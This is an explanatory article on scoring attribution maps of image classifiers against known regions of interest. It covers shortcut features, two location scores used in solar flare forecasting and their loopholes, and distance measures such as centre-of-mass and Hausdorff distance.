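# Evaluating attribution maps against known regions of interest

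## Attribution maps and what it means for the right location to be known

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image (or each moment of a recording) a number for its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture. Researchers compute these maps because the models, mostly deep neural networks with many parameters, are hard to interpret directly. For example, a radiologist who gets the answer "tumour" from a network isn't shown what in the scan led to it.

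Many methods compute these maps, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Evaluators therefore need some way to score a map. Where someone has marked the relevant place in the input, such as the outline of a tumour or the position of a sunspot group, an obvious approach is to check how close the highlighted pixels are to that place, or how much of it they cover. A location score is any number that measures this closeness or coverage. Such scores are easy to compute and read, but what they measure depends on the sense in which the right place is "known", and that word can refer to at least three different facts.

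### From classifier to map

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class, such as "glioma", "meningioma" and "pituitary tumour", and the class with the highest score is the prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a backbone that turns pixels into features, followed by a classifier head that turns features into a prediction. Training adjusts the model's parameters using images with known labels. These labels normally name the class of the whole image without marking where the evidence is, so ordinary training doesn't require the model to use any particular pixels.

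A post hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) describes the task as taking the model and one image and assigning a weight to every pixel. The literature calls the result an attribution map, a saliency map or an importance map, and Akhtar treats these terms as synonyms. For a model f and an image x with D pixels, the map is a list (e₁, …, e_D) in which e_j estimates the importance of pixel j to the output f(x). Each map is specific to one image and one class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog".

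Gradient methods measure how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. Deep networks are far from linear, so they approximated the class score near the given image with a first-order expansion, whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. A single backward pass computes all of these derivatives. The map takes their absolute values and, for a colour image, keeps the largest across the colour channels at each pixel. One weakness is saturation. Where the output is locally flat, the gradient is close to zero even for a feature that can change the prediction substantially.

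Class-activation methods compute the map from an inner layer of the network. The best known is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which uses the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and keeps its rough position. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse. In the networks of that period it had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224 by 224 image. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the map by enlarging it and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, with the output of guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that shows fine detail. Later work casts doubt on guided backpropagation. Sarpong and Commey report that Adebayo and colleagues found it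 gives visually similar maps after random numbers replace the network's weights.

Perturbation methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the single covering patch with random masks that dim many areas at once. Their method runs the model on each masked copy and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score it produced. A pixel's importance is therefore the expected class score when that pixel is visible. The method creates each mask as a small grid and enlarges it smoothly, because switching pixels off one by one can change a network's score sharply for reasons unrelated to the content of the picture. RISE needs many runs of the model, while a gradient map needs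 one pass.

### Drawing the region of interest

The region of interest is the part of the input that the evaluator considers relevant. For example, a brain scan of 384 by 384 pixels might show a tumour that, for simplicity, we treat as an ellipse 40 pixels wide and 30 high. An annotator could record the tumour in four ways.

| Form | What the annotator records | What survives of the tumour |
|---|---|---|
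| Point | One pair of coordinates, at the centre | Position only |
| Box | Two opposite corners | Position and extent; the box holds 1,200 pixels, of which about 940 are tumour |
| Outline | A closed curve about 110 pixels long | The border, from which the inside follows |
| Mask | A yes or no for each of the 147,456 pixels | The full shape, including any holes or separate parts |

A mask is easy to convert to a box or a point, but it can't be recovered from either without looking at the scan again. More than a fifth of the box in this example is tissue outside the tumour, yet a map with its highest value in a corner of the box would count as correct. The central point of a crescent-shaped tumour may lie outside the tumour. Some datasets supply more than one form. *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery* describes the brain tumour collection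 of Cheng and colleagues, which has 3,064 slices from 233 patients and includes both tumour borders and masks.

The form of the region also limits which scores an evaluator can compute. Distance scores measure how far the highlighted parts of the map lie from the region, and they work even when the region is a single point. Overlap scores compare the highlighted area with the region's area, so they need a box or a filled shape. Peak scores measure whether the map's highest pixel, or its few highest pixels, fall inside the region. Share-of-mass scores give the fraction of the map's total importance that lies in the region.

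### Three facts behind a "known" location

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives an example that separates the possible meanings of "the right location". A model has to classify X-ray images by whether they show a tumour, and every positive image happens to contain a small cross at the bottom. Suppose also that no healthy image has the cross, and that a radiologist has outlined each tumour. The right location could then be the outlined tumour or the cross.

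The annotated location is the outline. It is a fact about what a person drew, and about the instructions that person had.

An informative location is any place in the data from which the label can be predicted. This set has two, the tumour and the cross. The cross is probably easier to use because it is the same small mark every time. It is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the evidence the task is supposed to rest on.

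The location the model uses is the set of pixels its output depends on. Domeniconi and colleagues expect this to be the cross. A model that relied only on the cross would make no errors on images of this kind, and an attribution map that highlighted the cross would correctly show what the model uses while missing the outline completely.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) draws a slightly different distinction, between a ground truth about the process that generated the data, in which certain features are intrinsically responsible for the label, and a ground truth about the model's behaviour. Its notion of ground truth about the data is narrower than the one above. It would include the tumour but exclude the cross, because a mark on the film does not cause illness. The wider notion seems more useful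 for guessing what a model will learn, because ordinary training does not distinguish a cause of the label from anything else that predicts it.

The choice between data and model also arises inside some attribution methods, where its effect can be calculated exactly. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, assign each feature the average amount it adds to the output when features are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order. Computing them requires deciding what the output should be while a feature is still hidden. In a simple example, the tumour and the cross are yes-or-no features that always appear together, half the images are positive, and the model outputs 1 when the cross is present and 0 otherwise. One option fills in the hidden feature from its overall frequency, regardless of the visible feature. When only the tumour is visible,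 the expected output stays at 1/2, so on a positive image the cross gets the whole rise from 1/2 to 1 and the tumour gets nothing. The other option fills in the hidden feature with what normally accompanies the visible one. The tumour alone then implies the cross and raises the expected output to 1, so each feature gets 1/4, even though the model does not depend on the tumour.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the choice in its title and argues that the better option depends on the application. This is a problem for location scores because, on the same model and image, a score based on the radiologist's outline would favour the calculation that splits the credit.

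All three locations can coincide, though usually only by design. Domeniconi and colleagues built a set of images that each contain one of six shapes (a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty) in random colours, sizes and positions, on top of crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds for every class come from the same distribution, so they carry no information about the class. The annotated location and the informative location are both exactly the pixels that the shape covers. The models they tested reached around 99% accuracy on images with new backgrounds, where guessing among six classes would give about 17%. Only the shape could have made that accuracy possible, so the evidence the models use must also lie within it.

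We can infer only that the model uses something within the known region. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab* that a network that recognises squares may be using the whole square, its straight lines or just its corners, and that accuracy alone does not show which. They also trained a network on images with relevant objects planted both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. To address this, they designed the network along with the data, setting its weights by hand. Their main example counts the pixels of each of several colours and picks the most common, which guarantees that every coloured pixel affects the output and that all of them matter equally. Without that kind of control, a map that highlights only the corners of a square might be exactly right about the model and still score lower for leaving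 out most of the square.

An annotation can also be larger than the evidence it is meant to capture. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) gives an example from audio, where the region of interest is a stretch of time. In a synthetic set of drum recordings, the annotation spanned the full waveform of each hit, although most of the energy, and probably all the evidence the model needs, comes at the start. Methods that gave the tail of the hit low importance scored lower as a result. When the evaluators kept only the first 0.25 seconds of each region, the average score of their best model came very close to the maximum of 1. The ranking of the systems stayed the same, which suggests that an oversized region distorts absolute scores more than comparisons, at least when the real evidence lies inside it.

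In real data, the three locations can differ even when no one has planted a cross. The Cheng brain tumour images are a good example because they are widely used. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports classifying the tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. The proposed reason is that radiologists chose which slice of each scan to include, and their choices carry information about the type of tumour.

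In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained two versions of a standard network on this set and compared their Grad-CAM maps with tumour masks drawn by experienced radiologists. On pituitary tumours, both versions were more than 94% accurate, but the highest point of the map fell inside the mask in fewer than 13% of cases. The annotated location is known to the pixel, and earlier work has shown that the informative location extends beyond it. Which locations these networks use is still unknown, and Akter and colleagues state that their results do not establish whether features outside the tumour contribute to the predictions.

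Sometimes a shortcut has no location that an annotator could mark. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* traces one to a routine preparation step, the removal of the skull from the image before training. This steered the network towards volume-related features that the processing had artificially introduced, and brain volume would be hard to mark with a point or box.

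### Faithfulness and agreement with an annotation

An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on. A location score measures the map's agreement with an annotation, which is how well it matches what a person marked. The score is evidence of faithfulness only if we assume that the model uses the marked region.

Petsiuk and colleagues objected in 2018 that a classifier may use more than the object itself, giving the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly from the road, a map that highlights the road is correct but will score worse against a box around the car. Maps that highlight unexpected regions can even be the most useful, because they can reveal faults in the model. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using images from a search engine, and their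 maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. Anyone who had discarded maps for missing the white coats and stethoscopes would have lost this evidence. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers rebalanced the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

The same paper measured the two properties separately. For location, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on a modified peak test, against 60.30% for a rival method. For faithfulness, the paper compared each method's maps with the results of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.220 for the rival, both weak in absolute terms. Because Grad-CAM scored higher on both tests, it is easy to overlook that they measure different things.

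*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, makes clear that looking at the map is not enough to tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. The faults can also hide each other. In the X-ray example, a map centred on the tumour might mean that the model is sound and the map is faithful, or that the model relies on the cross and the method tends to highlight any lump with a sharp border. A map centred on the cross is just as ambiguous, since the model may be using the cross or the method may have failed on a sound model.

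Finding out what the model uses requires testing it. For models that answer questions about images, *AnswerMap* (2026) proposes two tests that need no annotated region. One has the model point to the object in question and checks whether the map is high at that spot. The other deletes the region that the map highlights, asks the question again, and compares how often the answer changes with how often it changes after a random region of the same size is deleted. The equivalent of the second test for the X-ray classifier would be to paint out the cross. If the tumour score drops sharply, but barely changes when an equally large patch of empty film is painted out instead, the model was using the cross. The result depends on what fills the gap, because an edited image may contain artefacts or fall outside the range of images on which the model was trained, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn.

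## The proximity score and colocation ratio in solar flare forecasting

In *Large Scale Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Explainable Solar Flare Forecasting Models*, Adeyeha, Pandey and Aydin (2024) proposed two location scores for known locations that are points in a public catalogue. The proximity score (PS) is the mean distance from each known location to the nearest highlighted area, so lower is better. The attribution colocation ratio (ACR) is the share of known locations that fall inside a highlighted area, so higher is better. They used both to compare two neural networks that forecast solar flares.

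### The forecasting task and its known locations

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun, and strong ones can disrupt satellites and power grids. Astronomers sort flares by peak X-ray brightness into classes A, B, C, M and X, each starting at ten times the brightness of the one before. The two networks forecast whether at least one flare of class M or above will occur in the next 24 hours. Their input is a full-disk magnetogram, a picture of the whole visible face of the Sun in which white and black mark magnetic fields of opposite polarity. Each image has a single label, "flare" or "no flare", based on whether such a flare occurred in that period. The training labels don't include where on the Sun a flare came from.

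The known locations are active regions, areas of strong and often distorted magnetic field around sunspots. *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (2026) describes them as the main source of flares. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) numbers them and records their coordinates, so every image comes with a list of points and no one has to outline the regions by hand. Because the references are points, a large, complex sunspot group counts the same as a small, simple one.

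An earlier study by the same research group used a narrower reference, the place where a flare later occurred. In *Exploring Deep Learning for Full-disk Solar Flare Prediction with Empirical Insights*, Pandey, Ji and colleagues (2023) checked maps by hand for 880 images that preceded an X-class flare and found that 870 of the maps were active at that place. Adeyeha and colleagues wanted to automate this check, but they also changed the reference. Their scores count every active region on the disk, whether or not it flares.

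Model M1 in the 2024 comparison is the network from the hand check, which was built on an older image classifier called AlexNet. Model M2 is one of three networks of different designs that Pandey, Angryk and Aydin (2023) trained in *Unveiling the Potential of Deep Learning Models for Solar Flare Prediction*. Adeyeha and colleagues do not specify which one. Both models learned from magnetograms taken between 2010 and 2018.

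### From an attribution map to highlighted areas

A distance needs something with a border, so most of the algorithm serves to turn the map's graded values into areas.

Guided Grad-CAM produces the attribution map, which the algorithm resizes to 512 by 512 pixels and rescales to values from 0 to 255. If the algorithm rescales each map separately, as the description suggests, a value of 200 may represent much weaker attribution in one map than in another.

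The next step is Canny edge detection, a standard technique for finding pixels where brightness changes sharply. It uses two thresholds, here 30 and 50. A change above 50 counts as an edge, a change below 30 does not, and a change in between counts only if it connects to an edge that has already been accepted. This produces thin lines around the bright patches of the map. The later steps ignore how bright each patch was, so a faint patch that just passes the thresholds has the same weight as the strongest one (a later section covers how much thresholds can change a score).

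DBSCAN, a clustering method, then groups edge pixels that lie close together and discards isolated ones as noise. Adeyeha and colleagues set the linking distance to 10 pixels and the minimum number of points to 2. These settings are permissive, because two edge pixels within 10 pixels of each other are enough to start a cluster. The cluster then keeps growing, with no limit on its extent, as long as another edge pixel lies within 10 pixels of one it already contains.

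The algorithm draws a convex hull around each cluster. The hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the cluster's points. This replaces thin lines with a filled area. It also fills in any hollow, so the hull of a crescent-shaped cluster includes the empty space between its tips.

The hulls then get a buffer of 5 pixels on the east side and 40 on the west, because solar rotation carries features about 13 degrees westward in 24 hours. On a disk 400 pixels wide, a feature at the centre would move about 45 pixels in that time, close to the size of the western buffer. Near the edge, where the surface curves away from the viewer, a feature going from 60 to 73 degrees would move only about 18 pixels. The buffer makes sense for comparing the map with a flare that happens up to a day after the image. For an active region whose catalogued position dates from about the same time as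 the image, it mostly makes the evaluation more lenient. A hull 20 pixels wide grows to 65 pixels, which more than triples its area.

Some buffered hulls lie close together or overlap, so the algorithm clusters them again, merges the small ones and draws a bounding region around each group. A circular mask removes anything outside the Sun, leaving the highlighted areas.

The active regions have to be on the same grid. Their positions start out as angles on the sky, measured from the centre of the disk, and the conversion divides each angle by the angle that one pixel covers:

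pixel x = centre + (angle to the west) / (angle per pixel)

pixel y = centre − (angle to the north) / (angle per pixel)

The minus sign is there because image rows are numbered from top to bottom. If the centre is at pixel (256, 256) and each pixel covers 4.8 arcseconds, an active region 480 arcseconds west and 240 arcseconds north of the centre is at pixel (356, 206).

Finally, the algorithm finds the highlighted area closest to each active region. If the region's point lies inside that area, the distance is 0. Otherwise, it is the straight-line distance in pixels to the area's nearest point.

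### The two formulas

For an image with n active regions at distances d₁, …, dₙ from their nearest highlighted areas:

PS = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

ACR = (number of active regions inside a highlighted area) / n

Adeyeha and colleagues multiply the ACR by 100 in their formula but report it as a fraction. They present the scores as complementary, with PS giving a continuous measure of distance and ACR a yes-or-no measure of correctness. The two scores can rank maps differently, as the first two rows of this invented example show for an image with three active regions.

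| Map | Distances in pixels | PS (lower is better) | ACR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 30, 60 | 30 | 1/3 |
| B | 0, 0, 200 | 66.7 | 2/3 |
| One area covering the whole disk | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Map A scores better on PS, and map B scores better on ACR. Map B highlights two of the regions but misses the third by 200 pixels. PS is a mean, so that one distance dominates it. ACR doesn't depend on the size of a miss, so a 200-pixel miss lowers map B's score no more than a 30-pixel miss would.

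Regions inside a highlighted area add nothing to the sum of distances, so PS equals the share of regions missed, 1 − ACR, times the average distance of the misses. For map A that is 2/3 × 45 = 30, and for map B it is 1/3 × 200 = 66.7. PS therefore combines how often a map misses regions and by how far. Reporting the average distance of the misses alongside the ACR would separate them.

The third row shows a more serious problem. A single highlighted area covering the whole disk gets a perfect score on both measures, on every image, whatever the model does. Neither formula penalizes highlighted area that contains no active region. Adding another highlighted area can never worsen either score, because it can only shorten the distance to the nearest highlighted area or leave it unchanged. Both scores therefore reward recall (the share of active regions that are highlighted) but ignore precision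 (the share of the highlighted area that falls on active regions).

The algorithm's settings make this possible. On a disk 400 pixels wide, about 130 specks spaced evenly around the rim would each lie within 10 pixels of the next. DBSCAN would link them into one ring, and the convex hull of a ring is the full disk. The map would be almost empty but would still get a PS of 0 and an ACR of 1. Nothing suggests that the real maps looked like this, but an evaluator who sees only PS and ACR can't rule out a milder version, with large hulls over mostly quiet surface. Adeyeha and colleagues don't report the share of the disk that the highlighted areas cover, which would help a lot because it is roughly the ACR that a map would get if active regions were scattered at random.

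### The test on 5,923 images

The test set has 5,923 magnetograms, sampled every four hours from January 2020 to December 2023. A complete set would have 8,766, so about a third are missing, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some may have been excluded because they show no active region, which would make n zero and leave both formulas undefined.

Over all images, the mean PS was 61.4 pixels for M1 (12% of the image's width) and 29.4 pixels for M2 (6%). The mean ACRs were almost identical, 0.553 for M1 and 0.550 for M2. Adeyeha and colleagues conclude that M2 aligns better with actual flare locations. The scores can't support that conclusion because neither formula uses flare locations, even though the algorithm converts them to pixel coordinates. Judging by the scores, both models' maps hit a similar share of active regions, but M1's misses were about twice as far away.

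The paper also reports the scores separately for true positives (correctly forecast flares), false positives (false alarms), true negatives (correct forecasts of no flare) and false negatives (missed flares).

| Outcome | PS, M1 | PS, M2 | ACR, M1 | ACR, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 59.43 | 52.03 | 0.574 | 0.463 |
| False positive | 52.95 | 55.63 | 0.511 | 0.446 |
| True negative | 61.70 | 28.53 | 0.561 | 0.562 |
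| False negative | 72.49 | 38.02 | 0.514 | 0.521 |

Each model's overall mean PS is very close to its mean on true negatives. M1 averages 61.4 overall and 61.7 on true negatives, while M2 averages 29.4 and 28.5. This is expected because flares of class M and above are rare. The paper gives no counts for the four groups, but in Pandey and colleagues' tests on images from 2010 to 2018, about two-thirds of all cases were true negatives for each of the three networks. M2's overall advantage of 32 pixels therefore comes largely from cases where no such flare was forecast and none occurred.

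On true positives, where the network forecast a flare and one occurred, M2's advantage in proximity score shrinks to 7 pixels, and M1 has the better ACR. M1's highlighted areas contained 57% of the active regions and M2's contained 46%. The two scores therefore rank the models' explanations differently, as they did with maps A and B, but this time on real data. M1 seems to hit more of the regions but miss the rest by a greater distance.

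The paper describes M2 more favourably than its tables support. It states that M2 outperforms M1 on false positives, but M1 has the lower mean distance, 52.95 against 55.63. It also describes M2's colocation ratios as less variable, but the table gives M2 the larger standard deviation on both true positives (0.342 against 0.306) and true negatives (0.328 against 0.305). The standard deviations of PS are about as large as the means, which indicates that many images have small distances and a few have very large ones. Images taken four hours apart show nearly the same Sun, so the 5,923 images amount to far fewer independent observations. Without group sizes or error bars, the false-positive gap of about 3 pixels probably means nothing, and it is hard to be sure about the gap of 7.

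### The right place when no flare is forecast

If most of the evidence comes from "no flare" forecasts, what a good map should show for them depends on which outcome the map explains. A map for "flare" shows what raised the flare score, even if the score stayed too low to trigger a flare forecast, while a map for "no flare" shows what counted in favour of a quiet day. Adeyeha and colleagues do not specify which they computed for "no flare" forecasts.

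In the earlier hand check, Pandey and colleagues made maps for the "flare" class even when the network had forecast no flare. In all 86 cases where the network missed an X-class flare, the map was active where the flare later occurred. They took this as a sign that the model could locate the flare even when it failed to classify it. Because a map can be in the right place when the forecast is wrong, a location score on such images has little to do with the quality of the forecast.

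Maps for "no flare" predictions are harder to judge. The best evidence for a quiet day is probably the absence of large, complex active regions, which has no specific location on the disk. A network might reasonably use wide areas of undisturbed surface. A faithful map would then spread over much of the disk and, because of the loophole above, could score well for reasons unconnected with active regions. If a network relied on one quiet patch far from any active region, its map would get a poor PS but might be just as faithful. M2's low PS on true negatives may mean that its maps stayed close to active regions, or that they had more scattered highlights, which shorten the distance to every miss. The ACRs are too similar to show which explanation is right.

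An image labeled "no flare" can still be followed by a weaker flare. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Solar Flare Prediction with post hoc Attention* (2023) describes one such image, where the attribution map showed that the model relied mainly on one active region. That region later produced a C7.1 flare, which is below class M and so counts as "no flare" under the forecasting rule.

### Why every active region counts

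One alternative is to score maps only against the region that flares. Adeyeha and colleagues don't discuss this choice directly, but their aims suggest two reasons against it. First, they want a method that works in near real time, and the active regions are known when the image arrives, while the flaring region is known only afterwards. Second, true negatives and false positives have no flare of class M or above to serve as a reference, so most images would get no score.

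On the images that matter most, the scores are better for the wrong kind of map. Suppose an image has seven active regions, one of which is about to produce a large flare, and a model correctly relies on that one alone. A faithful map would highlight only that region, for an ACR of 0.14. If the other six lie 150 pixels away on average, the PS is 129, more than twice as bad as M1's mean. A model that responded to all seven regions, without distinguishing dangerous from harmless ones, would get an ACR of 1 and a PS of 0.

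The 2024 scores penalize a kind of selectivity that the same group had praised a year earlier. Pandey and colleagues had counted it as a strength that their model highlighted specific active regions, including small ones near the edge of the disk, when larger ones were present.

A middling ACR such as 0.55 is ambiguous because it could come from a model that overlooks relevant regions or from one that rightly ignores irrelevant ones. It would be more informative to grade the regions by how likely they are to flare, or to examine the highlighted area's physical properties as well as its position, as Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026) did with magnetic measurements in *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*.

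### Maps with no highlighted area

The published algorithm has no rule for a map that yields no cluster. The ACR is then naturally 0, but "the distance to the nearest highlighted area" is undefined. Grad-CAM can produce such a map because it sets negative totals to zero. If nothing in the image supports the chosen class, the whole map can be zero, and rescaling it cannot create an edge. This seems most likely for "flare" maps on very quiet days, which again affects the true negatives.

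The choice of rule can greatly change the mean PS. Suppose nine maps each have a PS of 30 and a tenth map is empty. Leaving out the empty map gives a mean of 30. Assigning it a distance of 400 pixels, the width of the disk in the earlier example, gives 67. This difference is larger than the one between M1 and M2.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the published averages do not all cover the same images. An overall mean must equal the average of the four group means, weighted by group size. M2's overall PS is only 0.89 above its true-negative PS. Any mix of the other three groups that raises PS by so little would lower the ACR by only about 0.004, from 0.562 to 0.558, yet the reported overall ACR is 0.550. Either one of the figures is wrong or PS and ACR were averaged over different sets of images. Empty maps could produce this mismatch if they counted as 0 in the ACR, were excluded from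 the PS, and were more common in some groups than in others. That is only a guess, and an error in a table would explain the mismatch equally well.

Later work connected with the group does not resolve this. Pandey's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Deep Learning For Prediction Of Rare Events*, lists both human-centred and automated evaluation of explanations among its contributions. In *Integrating Full-Disk and Active-Region Models for Reliable Forecasting of Solar Flares*, Le, Chataut and Pandey use the maps differently, without PS or ACR. They run three attribution methods on the full-disk model and treat areas that all three highlight as candidates. They then validate the candidates with occlusion (covering patches of the image) and pass a close-up of each chosen area to a second network, which makes its own forecast. Unlike the two location scores, occlusion tests what the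 model depends on. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the areas supplied by the maps limits the second stage.

### Weighting active regions directly

A newer model avoids most of these difficulties by building the active regions into the network. Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, cut each active region out of the solar image and feed the cutouts to the network separately. The network turns each cutout into a list of numbers and gives it a raw importance score aᵢ. It converts these scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

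αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

If three regions have raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. The network then averages the lists using these weights and makes its forecast from the result. As with M1 and M2, training uses only the label "flare" or "no flare" for the whole observation.

Here the score is computed directly from the model's region weights, without edge detection, a hull or a buffer. A model also can't score well by highlighting the whole disk, because giving more weight to one region leaves less for the others. Bauer and colleagues also chose the narrower reference. They looked only at observations followed by a flare of class M or above, and checked whether the region with the highest weight was the one that a separate catalogue lists as the source. It was in 87.1% of cases, excluding observations with a single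 active region, where the answer is trivial. The source was always among the top two.

These figures are impressive, but they come from a narrow test. The catalogue limited it to part of 2017. Observations are two hours apart, so one flare can supply up to twelve positive cases in which the Sun looks much the same. The test also seems to have favoured flares that are easy for the model to forecast. When Bauer and colleagues removed the 2017 cases with no catalogued source region, they lost about 20% of the correctly forecast cases and about 70% of the missed ones. They suggest that some of the missed flares may have come from outside any active region, in areas that ARENA cannot cover.

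A region's weight also sets how much of that region goes into the average, but it doesn't determine how the network uses that average, so a region with a high weight could in principle push the forecast towards "no flare". Removing the top-weighted region and checking whether the flare probability falls would test this, much like painting out the cross in the X-ray example. Something close to this test happened naturally in ARENA's record. One active region held most of the weight through much of July 2017, and when it disappeared from the data on July 18, the flare probability dropped.

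The same episode is relevant to the problem of negative labels. The region produced two flares of class M or above, and ARENA made correct forecasts for nearly all observations in the 24 hours before each flare. It also raised false alarms before and after those windows, and the weight was still on the same region. Bauer and colleagues think the model had learned that the region was prone to flare over several days, while the label switches on and off at a sharp 24-hour boundary.

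## Other ways to measure distance between a map and a region

The proximity score measures distance only from the known locations to the map. Other measures also include the distance from the map back to the region, or use the map's graded values directly without first dividing it into areas. Each misses some errors.

### One region and six maps

The table compares six maps for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, where the region is a square of 10 by 10 pixels in the middle. The first map highlights exactly the region. The second and third each highlight a square of the same size to its right, missing the region by 3 and 9 pixels respectively. The fourth highlights a thin ring with a radius of 20 pixels around the region. The fifth highlights exactly the region plus one pixel in a corner of the image, and the sixth highlights the whole image. Within each map, all highlighted pixels have equal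 importance, and the values add up to 1. All distances in the table are in pixels.

| Map | Region pixels covered | Between centres of mass | One-way, region to map | One-way, map to region | Attribution-weighted | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cover | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Square, misses by 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12.7 | 12 |
| Square, misses by 9 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18.5 | 18 |
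| Ring | 0 | 0 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 20.2 | 16.2 |
| Exact cover and a stray pixel | 100 | 0.7 | 0 | 63.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Whole image | 100 | 0 | 0 | 63.6 | 38.4 | 34.4 |

Any overlap score is zero for both misplaced squares, but every distance in the table differs between them. The distances are 12 and 18, larger than the gaps of 3 and 9, because they reflect how far the whole square is from its proper place.

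### Distance between centres of mass

The centre of mass of a map is the average position of its pixels, weighted by importance. If pixel i has importance Aᵢ and position pᵢ:

centre = (A₁p₁ + … + A_Dp_D) / (A₁ + … + A_D)

The region's centre is the plain average position of its pixels, and the score is the straight-line distance between the map's centre and the region's centre. Computing this score requires no threshold. Researchers often divide it by the length of the image's diagonal to compare images of different sizes.

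This measure doesn't account for shape or spread. The ring doesn't touch the region, but its centre of mass is at the region's centre, so it gets a perfect 0. The map that highlights everything also gets 0. A uniform map's centre of mass is always in the middle of the image, so it will score well on any dataset where the object tends to be in the middle.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, used the distance to test a method that combines Grad-CAM maps from all of a network's convolutional layers. On photographs with outlined objects, the distance averaged 0.059 of the diagonal for their method and 0.074 for ordinary Grad-CAM, or about 19 and 23 pixels on a 224 by 224 image. However, they adjusted a setting in their method for each image to bring the map as close as possible to the annotation, and they present the result as an upper bound. Ordinary Grad-CAM has no such setting,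 so some of the gap may come from the tuning.

In *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides*, Koparir, Tarakci Gencer and Sengur (2026) trained networks to detect folds in thin slices of tissue and compared Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn masks of the folds in 29 images. The average distance between the centres ranged from 0.0896 of the diagonal for testis to 0.1664 for brain, or about 28 and 53 pixels at the networks' input size. They read the testis figure as good agreement, but 28 pixels is an eighth of the image's width. Across all organs, the overlap between the highlighted area and the fold was only 14% of the area covered by either, and the map's highest point fell inside the fold in only 41% of images (in none of the brain images). The differences between organs are very uncertain because the 29 images were spread over five organs. A long, curved fold can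 also have its centre outside itself, like the crescent-shaped tumour.

Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of medical image classifiers, defines "center of mass distance" as the distance from the map's centre of mass to the centre of the image. This measure doesn't use a region, so a small value means only that the map is balanced around the middle of the image.

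Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, also measured from the image centre, because the brain changes in schizophrenia are subtle and spread out, and so they had no lesion to use as a reference. They wanted to know whether a network's maps were consistent from one patient to the next and different between patients and healthy controls. Of their seven networks, BrainID had an average distance of 7.69 for patients and 15.95 for controls, and ResNet18 had 6.09 for patients and 13.03 for controls.

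These figures seem to be in voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and the two networks used grids of different sizes. BrainID's 7.69 is about 6% of the width of its 128-voxel grid, while ResNet18's 6.09 is almost 10% of the width of its 64-voxel grid. The raw numbers therefore rank the two networks in the wrong order. Jelitzki and colleagues warn that two hot spots on opposite sides of the brain would also give a central value, and that the centre of mass does not show where a network's attention is high.

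### Hausdorff distance, one-way and two-way

The Hausdorff distance is the worst mismatch between two shapes. *Adaptive Dual Residual U-Net with Attention Gate and Multiscale Spatial Attention Mechanisms* (2026) gives the standard definition, which takes the larger of two one-way distances:

h(X → Y) = the largest distance from any point of X to its nearest point in Y

H(X, Y) = the larger of h(X → Y) and h(Y → X)

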